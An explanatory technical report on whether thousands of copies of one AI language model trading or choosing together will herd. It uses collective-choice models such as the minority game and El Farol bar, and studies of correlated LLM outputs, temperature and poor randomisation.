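# Predicting herding among copies of one AI model from the one-peak to two-peak transition in collective choice

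## Background: collective choice, herding and copies of a model

Suppose 1,000 instances of one AI language model each run a separate trading account, and all decide in the same minute whether to buy or sell the same stock. They share one set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to text. If about 500 buy and 500 sell, their orders roughly cancel, but if 950 sell, the price will probably fall until other traders buy the large surplus of shares. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes a simulated market called TwinMarket with up to 1,000 investor agents, where optimistic beliefs spread and grew into self-fulfilling bubbles.

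Physicists and economists were modelling situations like this long before language models existed. In their models, each member of a population picks one of two options. Many of these models have a tipping point that separates balanced choices from herding, where most of the population ends up with the same option even if neither is better. The question is whether that tipping point predicts what happens when many copies of one AI model act in the same market or on the same platform.

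### Collective choice

Count each purchase as +1 and each sale as −1. The collective choice, M, is the average of all the agents' choices in one round:

M = (number of buyers − number of sellers) / N

where N is the number of agents. An even split gives M = 0, and 950 sellers among 1,000 agents give M = −0.9. Sinha and Raghavendra, in *Emergence of two-phase behavior in markets through interaction and learning in agents*, use M for populations of buyers and sellers or of voters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, compute the same quantity for groups of agents that all run one language model.

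Each round gives one value of M, and many rounds give a distribution. A one-peaked (unimodal) distribution has a single most likely value, and a two-peaked (bimodal) one has two that are well separated. The average of M does not distinguish them, because it is zero both for a population that always splits evenly and for one that spends half its time at 90% buyers and half at 90% sellers. A single peak can also lie away from zero, for example on the positive side when all agents prefer buying.

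Two-peaked distributions appear in human data. Sinha and Raghavendra cite the opening-week earnings of films released in the United States between 1999 and 2003, the Democratic share of the vote across House districts in 2000, and the imbalance between buying and selling in financial markets. They explain the pattern with a model of imitation and learning.

Populations of AI agents can produce either one peak or two. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) asked 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B a politically contested question, then let one agent at a time see the others' opinions and restate its own. When 35 of the 50 started on the side the model does not favour by itself, some runs ended near M = +1 and others near −1, giving two peaks. When 45 started there, nearly every run ended at −1, giving a single peak.

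### What coin flips would produce

To interpret a lopsided result, we need to know how lopsided chance alone would make it. The usual baseline is a population in which every agent flips a fair coin. Each choice is then +1 or −1 with equal probability and has variance 1. Variances of independent choices add, so the sum of N choices has variance N. M is that sum divided by N, so its variance is N/N² = 1/N. The standard deviation of M, its typical distance from zero, is therefore 1/√N.

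| Agents | Standard deviation of M | Standard deviation in number of buyers | Chance that at least 60% pick the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 16 | less than one in a billion |

If 1,000 agents each flip a fair coin to decide whether to buy, the number of buyers falls between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A 60–40 split would be overwhelming evidence that they were not just flipping fair coins. Among 11 agents, a split about that uneven is common by chance, and several experiments with language models use groups about that small.

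*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports the baseline on a different scale, the volatility σ²/N, which is the variance of the summed choices divided by the number of agents. Independent fair coin flips give a volatility of 1 at every group size, so a value of 2 means twice the variance that coin flips would give.

### Herding and its two causes

From here on, herding means that far more agents choose one side than would if each chose independently, whatever the cause. Many economists use the word more narrowly. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines an investor as herding only if knowing what others decided changes her own decision. If everybody sells shares because interest rates jump, the paper calls this "spurious herding", since the investors did not copy each other.

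The broad sense of herding is closer to what people measure. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a widely used statistic from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny that compares how many fund managers traded a stock in the same direction with how many would have done so if they had traded independently. For American mutual funds between 1974 and 1984, the excess was small, about 2.5 funds in every 100. The statistic does not show whether the extra funds copied one another or read the same earnings report.

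Imitation means that an agent becomes more likely to choose an option because others chose it. Shared response means that agents choose alike because they apply the same policy to the same input, without reacting to one another. Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, includes both in one model, where a choice depends on the agent's own inclination, public information that reaches everybody, and what other agents did. Agents can imitate one another without observing each other directly. Bouchaud notes that a price change can serve as a rough indicator of total demand, so a trading agent that sees only the price still learns something about what other agents did.

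Shared response is a particular concern when the agents are copies, because it can produce two peaks without any interaction. Suppose that none of the 1,000 copies sees what the others do, and that each buys with probability 0.7 after good morning news and 0.3 after bad news. M will be close to +0.4 on good mornings, give or take 0.03, and close to −0.4 on bad ones. After a few months, the recorded values of M will form two clear peaks with nothing between them.

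The economist Charles Manski calls the general difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing anything about optics. However long the observer watches, the movements alone will not show whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Manski concludes that data on similar behaviour must be combined with assumptions about how individuals decide. Copies of a model are easier to study than people in this respect, because an experimenter can present the same situation again without the information about other agents and check whether the copies still agree.

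### What makes a change a phase transition

A phase transition is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour at a critical value of some parameter, and it becomes sharper as the system grows. A simple example is the majority-vote model, which *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (Aranha, Porciúncula and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model of choices between two alternatives, such as buying or selling a stock. Each agent adopts the majority choice of its neighbours with probability 1 − q and the opposite choice with probability q. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, the critical value of q is about 0.075. Below it, one option can hold a lasting majority across the whole population. Above it, dissent breaks up the majority, the two options balance, and the two peaks in the distribution of M merge into one.

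A true phase transition exists only in the limit of infinitely many agents. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation* (Toral and Tessone, 2018) shows how a finite population changes the transition in a model where people repeatedly meet in small random groups and adopt the local majority view, with ties going to a favoured option. In an infinite population, the favoured option wins if its initial support exceeds a critical share and loses otherwise. In a population of N people, the outcome is uncertain within a band around that share. The band's width is of order 1/√N, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 people and 0.001 for a million. In simulations over that range of population sizes, the transition sharpened as predicted.

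A population can also become very lopsided gradually, without going through a transition. Suppose 1,000 copies choose independently, and each one's probability of buying rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in small steps. The peak in the distribution of M slides from 0 to 0.8 but never splits, and there is no critical value around which a larger population would make the change more abrupt.

Small populations can also mislead because some thresholds depend on population size. Toral and Tessone studied a version of the discussion model in which people stay in fixed places and talk only with those nearby. Simulations at any one size show what looks like a critical share, but this share falls by a factor of about nine for every hundredfold increase in population size, and would be zero in an infinite population. Toral and Tessone argue that the change in behaviour is still real for a group of a given size,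 since real social groups are finite. But a threshold of this kind measured with 50 agents would be too high for 1,000.

### How a model chooses, and how copies differ

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token it knows, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature, T, is a setting that divides the scores before the conversion. If only the answers "buy" and "sell" are in play, and "buy" scores higher by an amount d, then

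P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With d = 1 and T = 1, each copy buys with probability 0.73, so a thousand copies will produce about 730 buyers. At T = 0.2 the same scores give a probability of 0.993, and the copies are close to unanimous. At T = 0 the highest-scoring token always wins, and identical prompts should give identical answers. Lowering the temperature can thus turn a modest majority into near-total agreement, even among copies that have no information about one another. If d is zero, the copies split evenly at any temperature above zero.

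In practice, many agents write out some reasoning before they answer, and chance affects every token of it, so two copies with the same prompt can reach opposite conclusions. The probability of buying then has to be estimated by running the prompt many times. Even when agents answer immediately, temperature can matter less than the formula suggests. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia asked agents for only an opinion, at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and found no substantial difference in how their choices followed the group. One possible reason is that temperature does not control variation in the prompts, which listed the other agents under random names and could swap the labels of the two options between calls.

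Developers cannot always adjust the temperature, either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for developers who use models through OpenRouter, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature they specify. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report getting an error when they try to set it. A developer who wants copies of such a model to disagree more will have to vary something else.

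Copies here are instances of a model with the same weights. When they receive the same prompt, they differ only in sampling randomness, but their prompts can also differ if each includes the copy's private history. In the experiment by Chong and colleagues, which includes a population of 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro at temperature 1.0, every agent sees which side won each of the last three rounds, along with its own recent choices, payoffs and total score. At first, the copies differ only in sampling. Once two of them choose differently, their records differ, and so do their next prompts.

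Operators can also write different prompts, telling one copy to protect its capital and another to chase gains. Instances of different model versions have different weights, so they are not copies in this sense, though they may still behave alike. Chong and colleagues also mix Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family, so their mixed populations contain both copies and instances of a related model.

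### The question in two parts

The payoffs may strongly affect whether populations of copies enter the two-peaked regime at all under conditions that resemble a market or a platform. Chong and colleagues, for instance, use the minority game, in which the agents on the less crowded side win, so agreeing with the majority means losing.

The collective-choice models attribute the second peak to agents reacting to one another. Copies of one AI model could also end up on the same side because they apply the same policy to whatever they all read. The distinction matters in practice because hiding the crowd's behaviour from the agents should weaken imitation, but would not stop a thousand copies from reading the same headline in the same way.

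## How much copies agree when they cannot see one another

When all copies receive the same prompt, and it contains nothing about other agents' choices, any agreement between them comes from their shared response to that prompt. We need to know how much agreement shared response can produce, because only agreement beyond that level is evidence of imitation.

### One probability for every copy

Let p be the probability that a copy buys after reading a given input, such as a headline. The copies have the same weights and prompt, so p is the same for all of them. The software draws tokens separately for each copy, so once the input is fixed, one copy's choice gives no information about another's. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) also models separate calls to a language model as independent draws from one fixed distribution.

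Each copy's average choice is m = 2p − 1. For a fixed input, M has mean m and variance (1 − m²)/N. If p is 0.7, 1,000 copies will produce about 700 buyers, give or take 14, and a million copies will produce about 700,000, give or take 460. M tends to get closer to 0.4 as the population grows, because adding copies averages out the sampling randomness but doesn't change the lean they share.

When the input changes from round to round, p changes with it. In a large population, the distribution of M then takes the shape of the distribution of m. This is why the good and bad morning news in the earlier example gave two peaks. If most headlines barely move p away from one half, M has one peak near zero.

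A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows how general this is. Suppose the probability of any pattern of choices depends only on how many agents bought, not on which ones, and that this stays true however many agents join. The choices then behave exactly as if chance first picked a value of p and every agent chose independently with that p. Copies with identical prompts meet the condition, since nothing distinguishes them. The result applies whether or not we know what in the input moved p.

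Some populations that imitate also meet the condition. In one such population, agents choose one at a time. Each copies a random member of a pool that starts with one buyer and one seller, then joins the pool. The results are statistically identical to those of isolated agents whose shared p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so we cannot use values of M to distinguish the two populations, however many we record.

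### From pairwise correlation to volatility

The pairwise correlation ρ determines how widely M varies. Take choices that balance out over many rounds, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance between two agents' choices is then equal to ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the N individual variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

σ² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

Dividing by N gives the volatility:

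σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ

Chong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.16 among their 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula gives a volatility of 2.6, and they measured 2.59. The same correlation has a larger effect in a larger population. If it stayed at 0.16 among 1,000 copies, the volatility would be about 161, and the standard deviation of M would be 0.40, compared with 0.03 for coin flips.

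The formula holds whatever causes the correlation. For isolated copies with identical prompts, ρ is the variance of m across inputs, so it cannot be negative. If choices balance on average, the volatility of such a population therefore cannot fall below 1. A lower value means the agents differ in some way or react to something the others did. Chong and colleagues found a volatility of 0.67 among copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in one condition, and concluded that the choices were not independent given the shared history.

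Correlation can also miss herding entirely. If every copy buys with probability 0.95 whatever the input, M is near 0.9 in every round, but ρ is zero because it measures only agreement that varies between rounds. Any report of ρ or the volatility should therefore include the average of M.

### Two peaks without any reaction

The volatility formula gives the width of the distribution of M but not its shape. In a large population, a correlation of 0.16 is consistent with two peaks, if inputs push m to either +0.4 or −0.4, or with a broad plateau, if inputs spread m evenly between −0.69 and +0.69.

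In the case with two values, half of the inputs give every copy an average choice of +a, and the other half give −a. The product of two different copies' choices averages a² under either kind of input, so ρ = a². The distribution of M is an equal mixture of two humps, centred on +a and −a, each with variance (1 − a²)/N.

If the humps are wide, they merge into a single peak at zero. If they are narrow, there is a valley between them. In the normal approximation, which treats each hump as a bell curve, a valley appears once each centre is more than one standard deviation from zero. The condition is

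a² > (1 − a²)/N

Since ρ = a², this rearranges to

N > 1/ρ − 1

Chong and colleagues estimated that a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent picks its favoured side with probability 0.74, given the recent history of the game. This makes a about 0.47 and ρ about 0.22, so two peaks would appear with only 4 copies. With 11 copies, the valley between the peaks would be about half as high as the peaks, and with 1,000, almost no rounds would fall between them.

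For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the estimated probability is 0.539, which makes ρ about 0.006, so two peaks would need about 164 copies. The estimate is shaky, because a population with no lean would produce one at least as large in about 2% of simulated runs. If it is right, a thousand copies would form distinct peaks at about 461 and 539 buyers, even though the imbalance in each round is small. An experiment with 11 copies would show only one peak.

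In this calculation, no copy reacts to another, and each behaves the same way in a population of 3 as in a population of 1,000. The valley appears because the noise shrinks as N grows, while the shared lean does not. The lean need not depend on the crowd either, since Chong and colleagues show that a shared rule that ignores what the other agents tend to do produces the same correlation as a rule that opposes them.

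Something as trivial as the order in which a prompt lists the options can lead copies to make the same choice. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models in a two-player game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other by mismatching. In one version, the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option. Foster started a new conversation for every decision and varied which option the prompt listed first. After reasoning about the game, Google's Gemma 4 31B, in the role of the matching player, chose the first option in all 1,440 replies. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

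Across all prompts, each option received about half of the choices, as it would if every copy flipped a fair coin. But if 1,000 copies all received the options in the same order, and that order changed between rounds, M would jump between nearly +1 and nearly −1.

### How many independent agents a population is worth

Many users of a market want to learn something from the crowd's average judgement. Correlation makes that average less informative. The average of N independent choices has variance 1/N, while the average of N correlated ones has variance [1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally noisy:

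N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and then barely increases. At ρ = 0.16, a thousand copies are worth about six independent agents.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to language models that forecast and trade. A prediction market lets traders bet on which answer to a question is correct, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate. Each trial used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and each question had one true and one false answer. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B, all small and from 2024.

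To compare the models, Begin and colleagues ran every agent alone, so none of them saw a price or another agent's answer. They checked whether pairs of agents made mistakes on the same questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so two agents that both get a question wrong have chosen the same answer.

| Pairs of agents | Correlation of errors | Independent agents that ten are worth |
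|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.679 | about 1.4 |
| Different models | 0.396 | about 2.2 |

The correlation between copies ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Mixing models helps, but even ten agents running different models were equivalent to little more than two independent ones.

Begin and colleagues also let copies of Llama trade in turn while they could see the current price. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the market grew from 5 agents to 40. The market's accuracy was 66% to 70%, no better than a single agent's 70%. With ten traders, the distribution of the share who were wrong about a question had two peaks, one where everybody was right and one where everybody was wrong. The traders' errors had correlations of about 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.59 for isolated copies. Seeing the price may have added some agreement, but isolated copies already showed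 most of it.

These figures do not carry over directly to a stock market, because correlation depends on the questions as well as the model. Copies' errors are highly correlated if they almost always get some questions right and others wrong, but independent if they have the same chance of error on every question. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark of popular misconceptions may inflate the correlation. To predict how copies will trade, we would have to measure ρ on the headlines and prices they will read.

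Training appears to be one reason copies agree so much. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the model Tulu 3 before and after direct preference optimization, a training step that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer judges preferred. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the training improved individual answers while making a population of copies less diverse.

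### What a higher temperature can change

When a model answers immediately, raising the temperature makes its copies disagree more often by moving the probability of buying towards one half. The probability never reaches or crosses one half, so copies that lean towards buying at one temperature also lean towards buying at every other.

The table gives an example in which "buy" scores higher by d = 1 on half of the inputs and "sell" scores higher by the same amount on the other half.

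| Temperature | Probability of the favoured side | Pairwise correlation | Copies needed for two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 100 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 would hide the two peaks in a population of 50 copies, but not in one of 1,000. It would still help in the larger population, because the peaks would move much closer to zero.

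Experiments also show that raising the temperature reduces agreement between copies without eliminating it. Foster varied the temperature for three open-weight models that answered without reasoning. For Qwen3.8 27B, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.25 increased the average share of replies that chose a prompt's less common option from 9% to 31%. For Gemma 4, raising it from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share only from 1.5% to 7%. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*.

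Raising the temperature to reduce agreement also has a practical limit, because the replies get worse. At a temperature of 2, about 13% of Gemma 4's replies in Foster's game were unusable, sometimes because the model kept writing until it ran out of space. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies of Llama fell from 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.54 at 1.0, with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%, so the copies disagreed more partly because they were answering worse.

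When a model reasons before it answers, temperature can have a negligible effect. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked for 45%, it answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate calls. The results were essentially the same at the maximum temperature of 2.

### Whether copies can flip a coin when asked

Language models are poor at randomising on purpose. If they were good at it, shared leans would matter less, because an operator could tell every copy to buy with probability one half and the population would match the coin-flip baseline.

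Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, gave several models the prompt "Flip a fair coin." At a temperature of 1.0, GPT-4 answered heads 89% of the time, and Llama 3 did so every time. At 1.5, the figures were 80% and 97%. People also favour heads when they imagine a coin flip, choosing it about 80% of the time. In a group of a thousand, about 800 people would therefore choose heads, compared with nearly all copies of Llama 3.

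Newer models still sample poorly from probability distributions. Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. For each distribution, they made 1,000 separate calls and asked for one random value per call. Ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. Most models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 values in one reply, but the median model still passed only 7% of the tests. Within one reply, a model can compensate for the values it has already written, which copies that cannot see one another cannot do.

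In the most recent study, Foster asked models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Yang and Zhang had found the same pattern in earlier models, which answered "0" nearly every time when asked to give "1" with probability 49%. Raising the requested probability from just below one half to just above it can therefore switch a whole population of copies from one answer to the other.

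*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models show a good understanding of a distribution but fail to sample from it. Foster read a sample of replies from the matching game and found that in many of them the model worked out the correct probabilities, then argued for one option anyway. Gemma 4 wrote in one reply that it would ideally flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". If a model treats the task as finding the single best answer, its copies will tend to choose the same one.

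This may be why reasoning made copies more alike in Foster's experiments, even though it adds more points at which their answers can vary by chance. When the letters had unequal probabilities, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less likely one in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. Training probably contributes as well. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of randomness in language models, cites research by West and Potts in which base models generated random numbers better than aligned models, which have had further training.

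Showing each copy a record of its own past choices does not fix the problem. When Foster did this and asked for an even mix, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If copies start on the same side and then alternate, they will all switch together, and M will swing from one extreme to the other even though each copy's record looks balanced.

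A source of random numbers outside the model works much better. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The three commercial models used it in every decision with stated probabilities, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) lists other remedies, including letting the model run code or having it write a random string and derive its choice from that.

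Access to such a tool is not enough if the model decides when to use it. In the matching game, Foster raised the prize for matching on one option. This made the option look attractive, but the matching player's correct strategy was still 50–50. Claude Haiku 5.5 still drew a random number for nearly every decision, and its choices stayed close to an even split. Gemma 4 drew one for only 7% of decisions in these versions of the game, and as the matching player it chose the attractive option at least 96% of the time. Foster recommends that when the right probabilities are known, operators prescribe them and supply the random numbers rather than let the model choose its strategy.

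## Whether the payoffs reward joining or avoiding the crowd

The copies considered so far neither gain nor lose by agreeing. In a market or on a platform, an agent's payoff usually depends on how many others make the same choice. The payoffs reward joining the crowd if an agent gains when one more agent picks the same side, and they reward avoiding the crowd if the agent loses.

People choosing a messaging app gain by joining the crowd, because an app is more useful if more of their contacts use it, while drivers choosing between two roads gain by avoiding the crowd. *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, by Savit, Manuca and Riolo, gives other examples of competition for something scarce, such as animals foraging and firms searching for profitable innovations.

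A crowd can be useful evidence that an option is good even when it makes that option less rewarding. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant because the people waiting outside suggest that the food is good. Each extra customer makes the wait longer, so the payoff falls as the crowd grows, but imitation may still be sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the restaurants.

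### Markets reward both

In a financial market, an agent can gain from the crowd at one moment and lose from it at another. Suppose a share costs $100, each round of orders moves the price by $10 times M, and a dealer then fills every order at the new price.

| Round | Share of agents buying | M | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.2 | $102 |
| 2 | 75% | +0.5 | $107 |
| 3 | 10% | −0.8 | $99 |

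Agents who buy in round 1 pay $102. Others follow in round 2 and push the price up, so the early buyers gain $5 a share if they sell in that round, when only a quarter of agents are selling. If they wait until round 3 and sell with 90% of the population, they lose $3. *Modeling Market Mechanism with Evolutionary Games* describes the same pattern, in which a minority that leaves a trend in time profits at the majority's expense.

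When copies always trade in the same rounds, nobody buys after them. If they all buy at once, each pays $110 a share. If they later all sell at once, the price falls back to $100 and each loses $10 a share.

One way to model a mixed market is to give different agents different payoffs. In the mix-game in *Design in Complex Systems*, one group of traders scores by being in the majority and the other by being in the minority. But most of the theory started with games in which everyone wants to avoid the crowd.

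### The El Farol bar

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) described a problem inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide independently whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, and people know only how many came in past weeks.

When 100 people each want to go to a bar only if it will be quiet, any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all of them will go if they expect a quiet night and none will go if they expect a crowd.

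Arthur simulated agents who each had a random selection of forecasting rules, such as 6 or 12. Every agent uses whichever of its rules has been most accurate so far. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A rule that repeats last week's number forecasts 35, so an agent using it goes to the bar. A rule that repeats the number from five weeks ago forecasts 76, so an agent using it stays at home.

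Average attendance settled at 60, although it varied from week to week. Agents kept changing rules, but about 60% of the rules in use predicted attendance below 60 and about 40% predicted attendance above it. Arthur explained this balance by imagining a period in which 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd. Only about 30 people would come, so rules that predicted about 30 would become more accurate and agents would adopt them.

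This correction works only if agents have different rules. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if every agent had the same rules. If they also kept the same accuracy records, they would all trust the same forecast, and attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

### The minority game

Three years later, Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, turned the bar problem into a simpler game with two equivalent sides. It works as follows:

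1. An odd number of agents, N, each choose a side, such as buying or selling. Those on the less crowded side win a point.
2. All agents see the same public history, which shows the winning side in each of the last k rounds but not the number of agents on it.
3. At the start, each agent draws a few strategy tables at random, often two, and keeps them for the whole game. A table has one row for every possible history, so it has 2^k rows, and each row contains a choice.
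4. After every round, a table gains a point if its row for the current history contained the winning side, whether or not the agent used that table.
5. In the next round, each agent uses its highest-scoring table and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

With k = 1, agents know only which side won last time, so there are only four possible tables. "Repeat" chooses the last winning side, "switch" chooses the last losing side, and the other two always buy or always sell. Here are three rounds with five agents, starting just after buying has won.

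| Agent | Tables | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat, switch | Sell | Buy | Sell |
| 2 | Always buy, always sell | Buy | Buy | Sell |
| 3 | Repeat, always sell | Sell | Buy | Sell |
| 4 | Switch, always buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 5 | Switch, always sell | Sell | Sell | Buy |
| Winners | | 2 buyers | 1 seller | 2 buyers |

In round 1, every table's score is zero, so any agent whose two tables disagree tosses a coin. Buying wins, and "repeat" and "always buy" each gain a point. In round 2, every agent with one of those tables follows it and buys. Agent 5 has neither, so it sells and wins alone. "Switch" and "always sell" each gain a point, which makes all the scores equal again, so round 3 depends on coin tosses.

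Savit and colleagues found this two-step pattern in large populations with short memories. The first time a particular history occurs, the agents split almost evenly. The next time, they favour tables that would have won the first time. Each agent has two random tables, and there is a one in four chance that neither gives the last winning choice for that history. The other 75% or so of agents therefore choose the same side and lose. The tables' scores then level out, and the pattern starts again.

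### The crowded and coordinated phases

Savit and colleagues simulated populations of 11 to 1,001 agents with two tables each. The volatility, σ²/N, depended almost entirely on 2^k/N, the number of possible histories for memory length k divided by the number of agents.

When the ratio is small, the game is in its crowded phase, and volatility is above 1, the value it would have if players chose by coin flip. If k stays fixed while N grows, the typical size of M does not shrink as it would with coin flips.

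As the ratio 2^k/N rises, volatility falls below 1, so agents who care only about their own points coordinate better than if they chose at random. With 101 agents, volatility was lowest at a memory of 6 rounds, where the ratio is 0.63. With longer memories, it rose slowly back towards 1.

Volatility is lowest at the critical value between the two phases. Savit and colleagues estimated this value at about 0.5, and Slanina's *Social organization in the Minority Game model* gives a more precise 0.34. For 1,001 agents, that means about 340 possible histories, or a memory of between 8 and 9 rounds.

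The critical value also rises with the number of tables each agent has. Challet and Zhang found in *On the Minority Game* that it is about 2 with four tables and about 6 with eight. More tables make crowding more likely because agents are more likely to have one that recently did well.

The distribution of M also differs between the phases. Challet and Zhang found a single peak at zero above the critical value. Below it, the standard game produces three peaks, one at zero and one on either side, as we would expect from a population that alternates between even splits and rushes. A payoff that penalizes crowding therefore does not guarantee a single peak.

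### Crowds and anticrowds

The crowded phase exists because too few distinct tables are available for the number of agents. With k = 3, a table has 8 rows and there are 256 possible tables, but many are nearly the same. Two tables that differ in one row give the same choice for seven of the eight histories.

Challet and Zhang counted how many tables are substantially different. At most 2^k tables can all be unrelated, meaning that any two agree on exactly half of the histories. Each also has an exact opposite, which gives 2 × 2^k substantially different tables, or 16 for k = 3. If 1,001 agents draw two tables each, there are about 125 draws for each of those 16.

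*Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, by Johnson, Hart and Hui, uses this idea to explain the volatility. Agents using the same table choose the same side in every round, so they form a crowd. Agents using the opposite table form an anticrowd, which always chooses the other side. If the crowd has n members and the anticrowd has n′, together they affect the sum of choices as n − n′ agents moving together would, and they add about (n − n′)² to its variance.

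For example, a crowd of 300 and an anticrowd of 280 have a net size of 20 and add 400 to the variance. With the same total number of agents, a crowd of 550 and an anticrowd of 30 have a net size of 520 and add about 270,000.

When memory is short, each agent has a good chance of holding a table similar to the current best one. Few agents have to use a table that has done badly, so crowds are large and anticrowds are small. With a longer memory, some agents hold only tables that have done badly. They form anticrowds, which cancel much of the crowds' effect.

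When memory is very long, hardly any two agents have related tables, so they choose almost independently. Challet and Zhang calculated that with 101 agents and a memory of 10 rounds, an average of at most about 10 pairs of agents can have opposite tables. The two choices in each pair cancel out, which leaves about 81 unrelated agents and a volatility of about 0.80.

Following the score builds the crowd, so agents can gain by doing the reverse. According to *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game* (2012), agents who use their worst-scoring table can do better on average than agents who use their best.

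Members of a crowd choose alike because they apply the same table to the same history. This is shared response, since no agent imitates another. The agents still affect one another, because everyone's choices determine which tables gain points. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, note that in many cases, replacing the history with a random sequence hardly changes the results. A crowd can thus form around any signal that all agents read, even if it contains no information about the crowd's past choices.

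### A population of identical copies

Copies of one agent are the limiting case. If all N agents have the same tables, the same scores and the same way of breaking ties, they always choose the same side. The sum of their choices is +N or −N, its variance is N², and the volatility is N. The minority side is empty, so everyone loses every round. If 1,001 agents flipped coins instead, about 488 would win each round on average.

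Letting copies break ties independently helps little. Suppose 1,001 copies have the same two tables and the same scores, but each tosses its own coin when the tables tie. Two random tables contain the same choice in about half of their rows, and for those histories the coin makes no difference. For the other histories, tied copies split almost evenly, which puts one table ahead. The next time the tables disagree, all the copies follow the leading table and lose, which restores the tie. If every history is equally common, the copies are unanimous in about three quarters of rounds, and the volatility is about 750.

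Differences in scores are not enough to prevent herding either. In one of their simulations, Challet and Zhang repeatedly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best, which had the same tables but started with scores of zero. Once clones had filled the population, the result was "tremendous waste". When one of a clone's tables could occasionally change, fluctuations fell over time.

Copies can also do badly when they are only part of the population. In *On the Minority Game*, Challet and Zhang put a group of identical players into a population of 101, with a memory of 10 rounds. The group's average gain fell as the group grew and reached zero at 20 members. By then, whichever side the group joined almost always became the majority. The other players benefited, winning more than half of the time once the group was large enough.

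Language models can also condition on their own previous choices, which gives identical copies another way to separate. Reents and colleagues studied a population in which every agent follows one rule. Winners stay on their side, and each loser switches with probability p, independently of the other losers. The volatility for 1,001 agents, according to their formulas, is:

| Chance that a loser switches | Volatility |
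|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 |
| 0.5 | 112 |
| 0.2 | 13 |
| 0.002 | 0.006 |

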